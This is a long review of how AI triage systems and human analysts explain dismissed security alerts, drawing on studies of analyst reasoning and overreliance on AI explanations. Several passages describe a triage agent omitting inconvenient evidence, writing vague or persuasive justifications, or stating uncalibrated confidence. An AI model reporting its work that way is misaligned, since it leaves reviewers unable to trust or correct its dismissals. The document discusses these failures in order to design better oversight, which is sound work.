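The contributions also depend on the starting score, which is a particular problem for dismissals. Developers have to decide how the classifier should ignore a feature, and they often substitute typical values from past alerts. Most alerts are harmless, so a typical alert may already score below the threshold. If the starting score were also 0.08, the contributions would add up to zero, even though the system still dismissed the alert. The accurate explanation would then be that nothing about this alert raised its score enough to escalate it, and a chart of contributions doesn't make that obvious.

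The computation needed for exact Shapley values also grows quickly with the number of features. Two features require four scores, but 20 require 2^20, or just over a million. Programs therefore often estimate the values from a sample of feature combinations, so a reviewer may see slightly different numbers on a second run.

*Too Much to Trust?* (Rastogi, Pant and colleagues, 2025), a study of how SOC analysts view explanations, describes what eight attribution methods would highlight in a single log line. The line records a failed sign-in from 192.168.3.45 under the user name "admin", which didn't exist on that machine. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, gives high values to "invalid user", "admin" and the address. The other seven methods highlight mostly the same details.

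All of this concerns why the line looks suspicious. To dismiss the alert, an analyst would have to know whose machine has that address and whether its owner had mistyped a user name. The address is in a range reserved for private networks, so the machine is probably internal, and the SOC could look it up. An attribution method can't credit that information unless the classifier received it as input.

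### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the system to reach the other verdict. For the scanner alert, it would be "If the source had not been a registered scanner, the score would have been 0.40, and the system would have escalated the alert." Software produces such an explanation by changing the input a little at a time and looking for the smallest change that moves the score across the threshold. Changing only the hour is not enough, because a registered scanner in working hours scores 0.06, well below the threshold of 0.20.

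The reviewer now knows that the dismissal depends on the registration and can check that entry first. The Shapley values suggested this, but they didn't show whether removing the registration would change the verdict. A contribution of −0.28 might not change the verdict on an alert that scored far below the threshold.

Like an attribution, a counterfactual describes the classifier and doesn't show whether the registration is true. It also covers only the change that somebody chose to test. A reviewer may be more worried that an intruder has taken over the scanner. The machine would still be registered in that case, and the score would still be 0.08, because the classifier has no feature that distinguishes an intruder's use of the scanner from an ordinary scan.

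Counterfactuals can be unhelpful when a dismissal is well supported. Suppose a second classifier also receives the scan schedule, and either the schedule or the registration is enough to bring the score below 0.20. Removing only one doesn't change the verdict, so a search for a single decisive feature finds nothing. The reviewer might conclude that neither record mattered, when the dismissal had two independent grounds. Software can avoid this mistake by also trying pairs of changes, though this takes more computation.

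Counterfactuals are harder for a triage agent because it reads text and chooses its own searches. If developers remove the database entry and run the agent again, it may search elsewhere and find other grounds for closing the alert. They may need several runs to separate the effect of the missing entry from ordinary variation in the agent's behaviour.

### Similar past cases

A system can also justify a dismissal by citing precedent: "This alert resembles 14 earlier ones from 10.20.4.15, all of which analysts closed as scheduled scans." The software usually represents each alert as a list of values and picks the earlier alerts whose values are closest. Microsoft has added information about similar past alerts to the screen where its customers classify new ones, so human analysts can use precedent too.

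A reviewer can open the 14 cases and read what the analysts found. This helps if one of them contains a proper investigation, with the asset entry and the name of the team that runs the scanner. But the 14 cases may amount to only one investigation, if an analyst investigated the first alert and the system closed the other 13 because they looked like it. If that first closure was a mistake, the system has repeated it 13 times. WithSecure's users can review their previous resolutions if they think an automatic closure was wrong, so a direct link to the original decision would save them a search.

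Similarity also depends on which values the software compares. If it compares only the alert type and the source address, every scan from the Nessus server looks the same. If it also compares the target machines and the ports, it might detect that tonight's scan reached a payroll server that the previous 14 did not. The explanation should therefore include the differences between the new alert and its closest precedent. These differences may be small, because an intruder who takes over a scanner will try to imitate earlier scans.

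### Confidence scores

The shortest numerical explanation is a confidence score. For an alert with an attack score of 0.08, the system might record "dismissed, 92% confident". This can be read as a 92% chance that the alert is harmless only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 8% of alerts with this score actually come from attacks.

A single alert can't show whether a score is calibrated. The SOC would have to collect many alerts with similar scores and find out how many were attacks, which it rarely knows for dismissed alerts. Simple arithmetic is sometimes enough to show that a score is wrong. In the earlier example, the system dismissed 9,000 of 10,000 alerts. If each dismissal had a calibrated score of 0.08, about 720 of them would be attacks, but the whole set contained only 100.

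If the attack score were a true probability, the cost rule that Chowdhury and Tanvir use would justify an escalation threshold of 0.20 only if a missed attack cost four times as much as a needless escalation. That ratio is implausibly low for a SOC. The scores in this example are best treated as a ranking, which still lets a reviewer start with the dismissals closest to the threshold.

When a language model writes "92% confident" in its justification, the number may not come from a separate calculation. Reviewers should trust it no more than the surrounding text until someone has compared such numbers with outcomes. Even a well-calibrated score gives reviewers no facts to check, such as details of the scanner or its schedule.

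### Written accounts that cite records

A triage agent can explain its decision in ordinary sentences. For the scanner alert, it might write, "The activity is consistent with routine scanning, and no malicious indicators were observed." This sounds like an analyst's note but gives the reviewer nothing to check. A better version would be: "Asset entry A-2207 lists 10.20.4.15 as the Nessus server. Schedule S-114 has it scanning from 01:00 to 05:00 on Tuesdays. All 15 alerts fall within those hours." Software could check that both records exist and contain the stated values.

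Citations make an explanation checkable, but they don't guarantee that it supports the dismissal. Wei and colleagues built agents that must base a short rationale on evidence they retrieved. In one worked case, someone had invited a guest from another company into a Finance group. The system looked up the guest's directory record, found no administrator roles, and dismissed the alert with the rationale "Guest does not hold admin privileges under policy." A reviewer could confirm this in seconds, but it doesn't explain why an outsider needed access to the Finance group, and an attacker who wanted to read financial files might not need administrator rights.

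The instructions for that kind of alert also allow a failed lookup to end in dismissal. If the agent can't find the guest's record, it enters "Unknown" for the administrator role, and the policy escalates the alert only when the entry is "Admin". The paper's instructions for alerts about a user adding or changing a sign-in method are more cautious, because they escalate the alert when the agent can't find out how old the account is. A reviewer who read only the final explanations might not notice that the system handles missing data in opposite ways.

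Omissions are the main weakness of written accounts. Suppose 40 of the scanner's 2,034 events went to machines outside the approved scan, and the agent left them out of its account. Every statement in the account would still be true and supported by the records it cites. To find the omission, a reviewer would need a list of the searches the agent ran and what each one returned. An account can also cite records that didn't influence the verdict, and developers have to test for that separately.

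### A structured dismissal record

These forms complement each other, so a system could combine them in a record with fixed fields. The record below does this for the dismissal of the 15 scanner alerts. It does not follow any established standard.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict and code | Dismissed: registered scanner within its schedule |
| Benign account | A scheduled Nessus scan from 10.20.4.15 caused all 15 alerts. |
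| Supporting records | Asset entry A-2207, read at 05:12: this address is the Nessus server. Schedule S-114, kept by the vulnerability team: scan on Tuesdays, 01:00–05:00. Firewall log: 2,034 events from this address between 01:03 and 04:58, all to machines listed in S-114. |
| Searches that found nothing | Other kinds of alert from this address in the past seven days: none. Sign-ins to the server from unfamiliar addresses in the past 24 hours: none, and the server was sending its sign-in log throughout. |
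| Gaps | The agent had no access to the scanner's own job log, so it could not confirm that Nessus sent the traffic. An intruder in control of the server could produce the same firewall records. |
| Reopen if | A-2207 turns out to have been wrong on this date; S-114 turns out to have been cancelled; or a later alert suggests that someone has taken over the server. |
| Origin | Triage agent version 3.2, at 05:14, under a dismissal policy that the SOC manager owns |

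The benign account is a single sentence, and for a routine scan it may be all a reviewer reads. Software can fill in most of the other fields from the agent's search history.

Separate fields for supporting records and empty searches prevent the system from presenting one as the other. In the Finance case, an agent would have had nothing to enter under "benign account", because it had not found out who invited the guest or why. The SOC could require the system to escalate any alert where that field is blank. An agent might then fill the field with something vague, such as "routine collaboration", so the software should also require at least one record that supports the account.

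When a search finds nothing, the explanation needs enough detail for a reviewer to judge how strong that result is as evidence. The entry about sign-ins gives the period searched and confirms that the log was arriving. An interruption in the log would be listed under "gaps".

Some gaps are more tolerable than others. A SOC may accept that it can't rule out a compromised scanner every Tuesday morning, particularly if it monitors that server in other ways. But an unreadable asset database should prevent a dismissal, because the benign explanation depends on it. VEX has a status for unresolved cases, "under investigation", which a supplier replaces once it reaches a conclusion. A triage system needs a similar option so that it doesn't have to dismiss an alert before finishing its search.

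The field for reopening the case has a precedent in a small open-source project. Assay's *Code-scanning dismissal ledger* (2026) records a reason and a "revisit trigger" for every dismissed alert. The trigger must be a specific condition or date, such as "next major release" rather than "later". Under the project's rules, developers who are accepting a risk must also say so rather than call the alert a false positive. The ledger has only three entries, all for the same leftover test file, so it doesn't show whether people would maintain such triggers for thousands of alerts.

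A SOC could hardly track changes to the cited records by hand, but software can. DevGuard's documentation explains that a VEX justification "silently becomes false" if somebody later removes a protection it relied on. When an edit to A-2207 prompts a search for the dismissals that cited it, the software should compare dates before reopening any, because dismissals made before the address changed hands are still sound.

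The last field is adapted from the VEX requirements. In VEX, the author of a statement must be a person or an organisation, and any software that produced it is listed in a separate field. Separating them here too means the record shows which version of the agent closed the alert and who had decided that its evidence was enough.

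## A field exercise on whether analysts can explain their own dismissals

An obvious way to judge an AI system's reasons is to compare them with those that human analysts give for the same alerts. Moosmann and colleagues looked through 257 research documents and found that limited attention had been paid to how good the analysts' reasons are. In April 2025 they tested 12 analysts at the European SOC that supplied the scanner case. Most of the analysts' verdicts were right, but well under half of the right ones came with a reason that the researchers accepted.

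### How the exercise worked

The researchers took six cases from the SOC's own records, containing 24 alerts and more than 30,000 logged events in total. They used cases that were weeks old so that nobody would remember them, and had checked the cause of each against the incident files and the asset database. They classified four as false positives and two as true positives, but didn't tell the participants the split. For each case, participants chose one of the two labels and explained their choice in free text. A false-positive label is the closest equivalent to a dismissal in this exercise, although nobody closed an alert.

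Participants had 30 minutes, or about five minutes per case. They worked alone with their usual SIEM, case-management platform and asset database, plus a cheat sheet. The rules prohibited AI, which this SOC didn't use anyway. Most participants had spent ten years or more in IT, but none had been a SOC analyst for more than three years.

Three reviewers graded the explanations. One knew the SOC's internal context, and the other two were security researchers, one of whom had worked in a different SOC. They gave no credit for a reason given for a wrong verdict, and they counted "no time" as a missing answer. They usually gave credit to any other explanation that either showed an understanding of why the alert deserved its label or would help another analyst. The reviewers agreed on 82% of the grades. They discussed the rest, and the reviewer who knew the SOC had the final say.

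The reviewers accepted a reason only if it included something about the alert that wouldn't be equally true of the next one in the queue. They rejected "everything is normal" and "this is suspicious" because both only repeat the verdict. On a case about a malicious script, several participants wrote that the security software had recognised the tool as malicious. The reviewers rejected this too because, although correct, it would be true of any alert from that software. They accepted an answer that called the script suspicious because it was a PowerShell script (PowerShell is a Windows tool for running commands) that came from the Edge browser.

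This was a fairly lenient standard. Nobody had to cite a record, and one accepted answer was two words long.

### Right verdicts with poor reasons

The analysts got 60 of the 72 verdicts right (83%) and gave a valid reason for 22 of those 60 (37%). The paper's abstract gives 39% because it leaves out three correct verdicts that came with no explanation. The results varied a great deal by case.

| Case | Scored as | Right verdicts (of 12) | Valid reasons |
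|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Nessus scan | False positive | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' outbound traffic | False positive | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked connection to an attacker's control server | True positive | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks | False positive | 9 | 2 |
| Resent Wi-Fi traffic flagged as malicious | False positive | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script | True positive | 10 | 4 |
| Total | | 60 | 23 |

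The last column adds up to 23, but the paper's summary gives 22. Some grades changed in the reviewers' final meeting, so a correction may be missing from one table. The difference is too small to affect anything below.

In the scanner case, the asset database and the scanner's own identifier showed the cause. An analyst who looked up the address got both the verdict and the reason. Four people still failed to give a valid reason, including one who wrote "client access to the internet".

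The developer case was just as easy to label but almost impossible to explain. Machines in the developers' part of the network had made 1,340 outbound connections over two days, and a firewall rule written for developers had let them through. Eleven analysts correctly called this a false positive, and some said they did so because it felt normal. One of the eleven wrote "download Ubuntu", referring to a version of the Linux operating system. The reviewers thought this was not strictly incorrect, but the SOC's policy is to treat such downloads as true positives because they can conceal an attack, so the analyst's reason supported the opposite verdict.

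The only accepted answer was "developer test". One of the outside reviewers rejected it as too vague, but it passed because the reviewer who knew the SOC understood what it meant there. An outside auditor or a new analyst would probably also find it too vague.

In the participant-level results, 4 of the 23 answers on the two attack cases (17%) were dismissals. Three people called the control-server case a false positive, and one did so with the PowerShell case. Security tools had blocked the activity in both cases. One of the weaker participants explained a verdict with "action was prevented, it is OK". That reasoning is risky because a blocked call to an attacker's server still suggests that something on the machine tried to make it.

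### Who explained well

Participants' accuracy was a poor guide to how well they explained their verdicts. The four who got six verdicts right gave seven valid reasons in total, while the five who got five right gave 13. One person labelled every case correctly but justified only one. The participant who gave the most valid reasons, four, got a verdict wrong.

Moosmann and colleagues attribute the difference to method. The three people they identify as top performers had come from IT support, networking and software development. These three compared several fields in the logs, checked the SIEM against the asset database and looked for related activity. One of the three weakest finished in 18 minutes with high confidence, without looking at details such as addresses and domains. Another struggled with the search interface that the SOC used every day.

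Confidence and experience didn't help much either. A participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning, and one with a low opinion of their own SOC skills gave several usable explanations. These are individual cases, and the paper doesn't report a correlation. Its choice of top performers is slightly odd, because a participant outside that group gave three valid reasons and two people in it gave only two each.

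Participants often blamed missing information. But nearly everything they asked for, such as the role of a machine or the owner of an address, was already in the logs or the asset database, and they hadn't found it in time. Software could plausibly help by looking up the asset entry for every alert and showing it to the analyst.

The 37% figure describes what one team wrote down in about five minutes per case, and the analysts may have understood more of what they got right. Most said that they had too little time. Almost all of them normally ask a colleague when they are unsure, which the exercise didn't allow. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some may have known the reason but written it badly because they had little practice at writing explanations. Someone who reviews a dismissal months later, though, usually has only what the analyst wrote.

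### Dismissals compared with escalations

The paper doesn't report dismissals separately, but its case table allows a rough calculation. Across the four false-positive cases, analysts gave 14 valid reasons for 41 right verdicts (34%). Across the two true-positive cases, they gave 9 for 19 (47%). Analysts gave valid reasons less often for dismissals, but the sample is tiny, and a gap this large would turn up by chance about one time in three even if there were no real difference. The scanner case supplies 8 of the 14 valid reasons for dismissals. Without it, the rate drops to 6 out of 29 (21%).

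One of the four cases may not belong in the dismissal group. The scoring treats the Windows connectivity checks as a false positive, and Windows does legitimately generate such traffic to test whether it is online. But a footnote in the paper says that this host should never have produced it, and calls the case "a true alarm". The footnote may mean only that the rule fired correctly on harmless traffic, which would make the case a benign trigger. If it means that the alert needed action, nine of the 12 analysts were wrong to dismiss it, overall accuracy falls from 83% to 75%, and the share of right dismissals with valid reasons rises slightly, to 12 out of 32. An explanation that named the Microsoft test address would then be true and easy to check, but it would omit the crucial fact that this machine should not have contacted that address.

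The true-positive category is also ambiguous. One strong participant attributed the PowerShell script to a penetration test, and the paper quotes this answer approvingly, but many SOCs would close an authorised test as a benign trigger.

Analysts do less work before dismissing an alert, which is a better-documented reason to expect thinner explanations for dismissals. In *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025) recorded five junior analysts thinking aloud through 400 investigations at a commercial SOC. The analysts took a median of eight steps on alerts from attacks and four on the rest. They gathered evidence about the suspected attack or attacker in 89% of the attack investigations and 54% of the others.

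The analysts often looked for a quick reason to dismiss an alert. One began investigating a scan alert by asking whether the connection log showed a response, hoping it didn't. In 24 investigations the stated reason was "404", the code a web server returns when it can't find what someone requested. That reason is concrete and anyone can check it, but it only shows that those particular requests failed. Analysts also relied on memory. In 22% of the investigations they recalled related alerts, remarking for example that one "happens quite often", but Kersten and colleagues saw an analyst search the SIEM only once to find out how often an alert had actually fired.

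### Reasons spoken aloud and reasons picked from a list

An earlier study by the same Dutch group is the closest precedent for the exercise. In *A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts*, Kersten, Darré and colleagues (2025) gave four junior analysts ten alerts each from a pool of 20, so that two people saw every alert. The analysts used a prototype tool that prompted them for each kind of evidence. They got 36 of the 40 verdicts right and took a median of ten minutes per alert.

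These analysts also thought aloud, and the researchers didn't grade their reasons, so there is no figure to set beside the 37%. But the recordings include the reasoning behind each mistake, and three of the four mistakes were dismissals of real attacks:

- One analyst dismissed an alert because the attacker's control server was no longer active. It may well have been active when the alert fired.
- Another decided that an infected machine's contact with such a server was "just checking for a response" and so wasn't an attack.
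- A third saw no relevant activity in the 30 minutes after the alert. The tool's ready-made searches stopped at 30 minutes, and the analyst hadn't widened them.

All three had a definite reason, and two of the reasons were based on something being absent. If the analysts had written their reasons down, a reviewer could have spotted the problem quickly, particularly the half-hour limit.

The study used predefined reasons only in a separate experiment, whose analysis covers 54 students. After each alert, the students ticked the statements they had relied on from a list of 21. On the one alert that came from an attack, 13 students chose the wrong verdict, but six of them correctly reported the key fact, that the attacker's connection had succeeded. In the developer case, by contrast, the analysts reached the right verdict without knowing the key fact. Kersten and colleagues suspect that some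 students didn't know what the SOC counted as worth escalating.

Moosmann and colleagues chose free text partly to depart from this design. A list is easier to grade, but it suggests reasons that analysts might never have thought of, so their scores would probably be too high. Free text has the opposite bias, because analysts who know the answer but write badly score too low.

### Closure notes as training data and as a yardstick

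A SOC that wants to build a triage agent could teach it from the SOC's archive of closed alerts. Chen, Long and Wang (2026) take a similar approach in *REFINE*, using data from a large company's SOC. Their system writes and revises a triage agent's instructions based on analysts' daily decisions to dismiss or escalate alerts. They caution that these decisions reflect one company's assets and appetite for risk and are not a universal ground truth.

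Such an archive may be decent training material for verdicts. In the exercise, 41 of the 45 false-positive verdicts were right by the paper's scoring, although the other four were missed attacks. The written reasons are much more doubtful. If everyday notes resemble those from the exercise, about two thirds of the notes on correct dismissals lack a valid reason, and a model that imitated them would learn to attach a vague sentence to a verdict. Everyday notes could be better, since analysts have more time, or worse, since no researcher has asked them to be specific. A SOC could check by grading a hundred of its own notes. It could then train only on notes that name a record, after confirming that the record supports the closure.

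Another problem is that analysts may not have written the newer notes themselves. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) describe an AI assistant they built during 14 months of fieldwork at a university SOC. When analysts used it, they carried its output into the closing report more than 90% of the time. Anyone who compares an AI system's reasons with recent "human" notes from such a SOC would partly be comparing two models' writing.

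Even notes written entirely by humans are a low standard, because an AI system could explain its dismissals as well as the analysts do and still fail to justify most of the correct ones. It is better to grade both sets of explanations against an independently established cause, as Moosmann and colleagues did, although the confusion over the connectivity checks suggests that this is hard even for six cases.

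The exercise also weakens a popular kind of evidence for a product, how often its verdicts agree with analysts' verdicts. On the developer case, an agent that closes every alert from the developers' part of the network would agree with the official answer and with all 11 analysts who got the verdict right. It would get the same agreement score on this case as an agent that had found the firewall rule and checked that the traffic fell within it. But it would also close the alert when an attacker takes over a developer's laptop.

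Results on later alerts can reveal some of these differences. The instructions that Chen and colleagues' system produced caught every threat among 100 past alerts in each of four categories. On newer alerts, they again caught every threat in three categories but only 81% in the fourth. The instructions may have relied on a pattern that happened to fit the older alerts, or the analysts' standards may have changed. To find out which, someone would have to compare the reasons for the missed alerts with what the analysts had relied on, if the analysts had written it down.

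## What analysts ask for and what changes their decisions

Moosmann and colleagues argue that a SOC needs better decision support if its analysts struggle to explain their decisions. A triage system that explains its dismissals could provide some of that support, as long as the explanations help people notice when the system is wrong. Analysts give fairly consistent answers when researchers ask what they would like these explanations to contain. But experiments that measure decisions show that people can like an explanation and still approve more wrong answers because of it.

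### Preferences in surveys and interviews

Rastogi and colleagues surveyed 248 SOC practitioners and interviewed 24 over three months. They recruited through professional forums, networking sites and personal contacts, and asked people to pass the invitation on. This method reaches a hard-to-recruit group but, as they acknowledge, may favour well-connected people. Participants needed at least a year of hands-on SOC experience. The researchers showed survey respondents screenshots of two dashboards with feature attributions, confidence scores and attack timelines, and asked which formats they found most useful or trustworthy.

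Nine of the interviewees were tier-1 analysts, eleven were tier-2 incident responders, and four were tier-3 threat hunters or senior analysts. Their median experience was four years. Some also judged sample explanations that a GPT model had written for realistic alerts, such as one triggered by a phishing link. The paper's main findings come from these interviews. It gives no percentages from the survey, so the preferences below can't be attributed to the 248 respondents.

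During triage, the interviewees wanted a short summary, the indicators behind the alert (such as a known malicious domain) and the next steps. "During triage, I ignore lengthy explanations," one said. They rarely mentioned making real-time use of the feature contribution graphs or the prediction uncertainty field, though some thought feature scores would help in a deeper investigation.

Analysts also wanted local context. One participant complained that a popular detection product lacked "the organizational perspective", and another, a SOC manager, wanted to know how a system had arrived at its confidence percentage. Tier-2 analysts preferred an account that linked related alerts, while tier-3 analysts wanted to see how the model worked and how uncertain it was. Rastogi and colleagues therefore recommend giving a brief reason by default, with more detail on request.

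Most of this concerns why a system raised an alert, and some of it applies poorly to dismissals. A known malicious domain is a reason to escalate, whereas a dismissal relies on a record such as the Nessus server's asset entry. The next step after a phishing alert may be to isolate a laptop, but a dismissal has no next step unless the system names a check that could overturn it. Local context transfers best, because nobody can establish that a trigger was benign without facts about the organisation.

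Analysts' preference for brevity is riskier for dismissed alerts than for escalated ones. An analyst who receives an escalated alert will look at the evidence anyway, so the summary only has to get the investigation started, but a reviewer of a dismissed alert may read only the summary.

### The trust-explainability curve

Rastogi and colleagues summarise their interviews in a "trust-explainability curve". On the curve, trust is low when a system gives no reason, rises with moderate detail, and falls when the detail becomes overwhelming. They built it by coding each interviewee statement for the trust it expressed and the level of detail in the explanation it described, then averaging the trust scores at each level. They call the curve conceptual, and it does not measure how trust changed as analysts saw longer explanations.

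Twenty of the underlying entries, from ten analysts, appear in the paper's appendix. Averaging them gives the following.

| Complexity of the explanation | Entries | Average trust (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4 | 4.8 |
| Medium | 10 | 6.5 |
| High | 6 | 8.3 |

Trust rises with complexity throughout the published entries, so they don't support the fall in trust, though it may come from entries the researchers left out for lack of space. The coding is also hard to interpret. One of the two highest trust scores, at "high" complexity, accompanies a comment about how useful immediate action steps are, which sounds like a request for something simple. Too much detail plausibly puts analysts off, and other interview comments support this, but a designer can't tell from the curve how much is too much.

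More trust is also an improvement only if the system deserves it. Rastogi and colleagues report that participants were willing to accept less accurate outputs when the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. They present this as a sign that explanations are valuable, but for dismissals it is a reason for caution, because a language model can easily make an explanation seem relevant and well supported, and the reader won't know whether it is until somebody checks the records.

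One analyst said that information with 60% accuracy would still save time about 60% of the time, and that analysts would learn from experience when the tool was wrong. That is reasonable for escalations, where analysts see the mistakes, but they would rarely see wrong dismissals and so would rarely learn from them.

### Earlier interviews

Two earlier interview studies found that analysts wanted similar things. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. The interviewees complained of alarms from a "black box" and of tools that had too little information about the network or the business. The researchers proposed five properties that an alarm should have, including being explainable and contextual.

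In the survey, 15 of the 20 respondents agreed that keeping up with changes to the network was difficult but necessary for understanding an alert, and only one disagreed. This matters when a system cites local records to dismiss an alert, because those records may be out of date. Eighteen also agreed that automated systems alone could not carry out detection and preliminary analysis. The survey predates current triage agents, and some of the 18 might answer differently today.

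In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners in 2021 and 2022 about machine-learning tools. They described four kinds of explanation: highlighted features, a confidence score, similar examples, and the history of the object in question. The interviewees thought existing methods helped them understand a model and check whether it was correct. But they also wanted help understanding the security event itself and deciding what to do, which these methods provided less well.

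Some feared that explanations would overload or mislead analysts. They also didn't consistently find rules easier to interpret than machine learning, especially when a rule was complex or someone else had written it. So a faithful rule trace can still confuse a reviewer.

Like the study by Rastogi and colleagues, this one concentrated on detections, and all four of its sample explanations gave reasons to think a file was malicious. The 18 participants had varied jobs, and Mink and colleagues count only four who performed alert analysis. They are careful not to generalise from so few people. Still, the need for context is probably real, because all three studies found demand for it, in different samples and over several years. None of them measured whether context improved anyone's verdicts.

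### When explanations make people agree

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested explanations on decisions with known answers. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers for three tasks: judging whether a beer review was positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering logic questions from a law school admission test. An AI model recommended an answer each time.

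The researchers chose the questions so that the model was about as accurate as an unassisted person, which most earlier studies had failed to do. When a model is much better than its users, any explanation that makes them agree with it will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand it. Here the model was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions, so people could not get the best score by always agreeing with it.

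About 100 people worked under each condition. Some had no help, some saw the recommendation with a confidence score, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted words or phrases that supported the recommendation. For the logic questions, it was a short written argument.

On the beer reviews, people working alone averaged 82%. With the model's recommendation and confidence score they averaged 89%, better than either they or the model did alone. With an explanation of the recommended answer as well, they averaged 88%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve results on the other two tasks either.

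The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the model's mistakes on this task were mostly obvious, so people learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after every question whether they had been right, but reviewers of dismissals usually don't, so they have less chance to learn to do the same.

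Of the three tasks, the logic task has explanations most like a triage agent's written justification. The explanations for correct answers came from a preparation book, and the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same tone and at a similar length. Wrong recommendations therefore came with fluent supporting arguments, much like those a language model might generate for a wrong dismissal.

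Bansal and colleagues also tried showing the case for both leading answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the low-confidence recommendations less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy didn't improve significantly. The researchers suggest that people who distrusted the model still had to solve the problem themselves and notice the mistakes it made with high confidence. A "gaps" field in a dismissal record might have the same limited effect, making reviewers doubt the dismissal without helping them find the attack.

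### When explanations make checking cheaper

In these experiments, overreliance means accepting an AI system's answer when it is wrong. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right. If checking the explanation takes about as much work as doing the task, they may as well accept the answer or ignore the explanation. On this account, many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because the explanations didn't make checking any easier.

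They tested this in five studies with 731 crowd workers. Participants had to pick which of four exits led out of a maze, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The mazes were grids of 10, 25 or 50 squares a side. Some people saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the route, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list of moves ("left, up, right"). When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

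The main results below are estimates on the scale of the researchers' statistical model, not percentages. A positive number means less overreliance, and an interval that includes zero means the data don't establish a difference.

| Comparison | Estimated reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route instead of none, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted route instead of none, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
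| Highlighted route instead of none, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted route instead of written route, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted route instead of written route, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Bonus of $0.50 instead of $0.01 per correct maze, hard maze | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The highlighted route clearly reduced overreliance only on the hardest mazes, which took the most work to solve unaided. The written route contained the same information but was harder to follow, and it did no better than no explanation. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced overreliance.

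In a further exploratory study, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody in that group accepted a wrong suggestion. But the group had only 15 people, who each saw about three wrong suggestions, so the true acceptance rate could still be several per cent.

A dismissal that links each claim to its record is like the highlighted route, because the reviewer can check the claims with little effort. A paragraph about routine scanning that cites no records is closer to the written list of moves. By this reasoning, links should help most with dismissals that would take a long time to investigate from scratch.

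The comparison has an important limit, though, because the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a route that crossed a wall and was therefore certainly wrong, but a wrong dismissal may cite only true records. If an intruder controls the Nessus server, for example, the asset entry and the schedule will both check out. Easy checking probably helps reviewers catch a mistaken address or a scan outside its hours, but it could also give them false confidence about errors that don't show up in the cited records.

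### Why people may prefer the less useful explanation

Bansal and colleagues found that more participants rated explanations useful when an expert, rather than software, had chosen the highlighted text, but accuracy did not differ significantly on either task. The ratings were 53% and 38% for the beer reviews, and 50% and 40% for the book reviews. The researchers didn't test the ratings for statistical significance, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

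Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. It used "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an answer, for instance by delaying the AI's explanation. With it, participants accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones.

One reason for the gap is that reviewers notice straight away when a clear summary saves them ten minutes, but may never learn that it persuaded them to approve the dismissal of a real attack. Because most dismissals are correct, a summary that always persuades reviewers will nearly always seem to have helped.

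This can distort an evaluation. In an invented example, analysts review all 9,000 of the earlier dismissals, 40 of which are missed attacks. A persuasive explanation makes the analysts more likely to confirm each dismissal, including those 40.

| | Verdict only | With a persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct dismissals confirmed (of 8,960) | 8,064 (90%) | 8,691 (97%) |
| Missed attacks reopened (of 40) | 20 (50%) | 12 (30%) |
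| Reviews with the right outcome | 89.8% | 96.7% |

With the explanation, analysts needlessly reopen 627 fewer alerts but also find eight fewer attacks. Their overall accuracy rises by nearly seven percentage points, and they would probably prefer to have the explanation, but the tradeoff is worthwhile only if a missed attack is less than about 78 times as harmful as a needless reopening. An evaluation should therefore report separately how many wrong dismissals analysts catch and how many correct ones they confirm.

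### A trust experiment without analysts

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested ways of presenting a detector's confidence in a SOC, but their decision-makers were simulated. They used two classifiers on a public set of labelled network traffic and represented each interface by a fixed rule:

- with only a label on the screen, the simulated analyst escalates an alert if its attack score is at least 0.5;
- with a raw confidence score, the threshold rises to 0.7, on the assumption that analysts wait for high confidence;
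- with a calibrated score and a recommendation based on costs, the threshold falls to about 0.09.

For one classifier, there were 23,693 missed attacks with the label, 32,490 with the raw score and 2,286 with the recommendation. For the other, there were 27,400, 27,509 and 77, respectively. The recommendation interface also produced the most false alarms for both classifiers.

These figures show the effect of changing a threshold, but not whether a better display would lead an analyst to change it, because analysts in the simulation always follow the recommendation. The design also includes a safety rule that escalates uncertain alerts, defined as those with calibrated scores between 0.45 and 0.55. These scores all exceed the 0.09 threshold, so the rule never changes a verdict.

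Chowdhury and Tanvir propose a study with human participants as future work. In it, 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners would each triage the same alerts under all three interfaces, in varying order and without feedback, while the researchers recorded errors and time. This would test how analysts respond to confidence displays, but not whether a stated reason helps them catch a wrong dismissal. Participants might also remember alerts they had seen under another interface.

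### Testing explanations on wrong dismissals

None of the studies above had analysts review an AI system's dismissals. To test this, researchers could start with old alerts and staged attacks whose causes they had established independently. They would run a triage agent on them and select some of its correct and some of its wrong dismissals. The explanations should come from the agent's own runs, because explanations written by researchers might make the mistakes too easy to see, as in the mazes.

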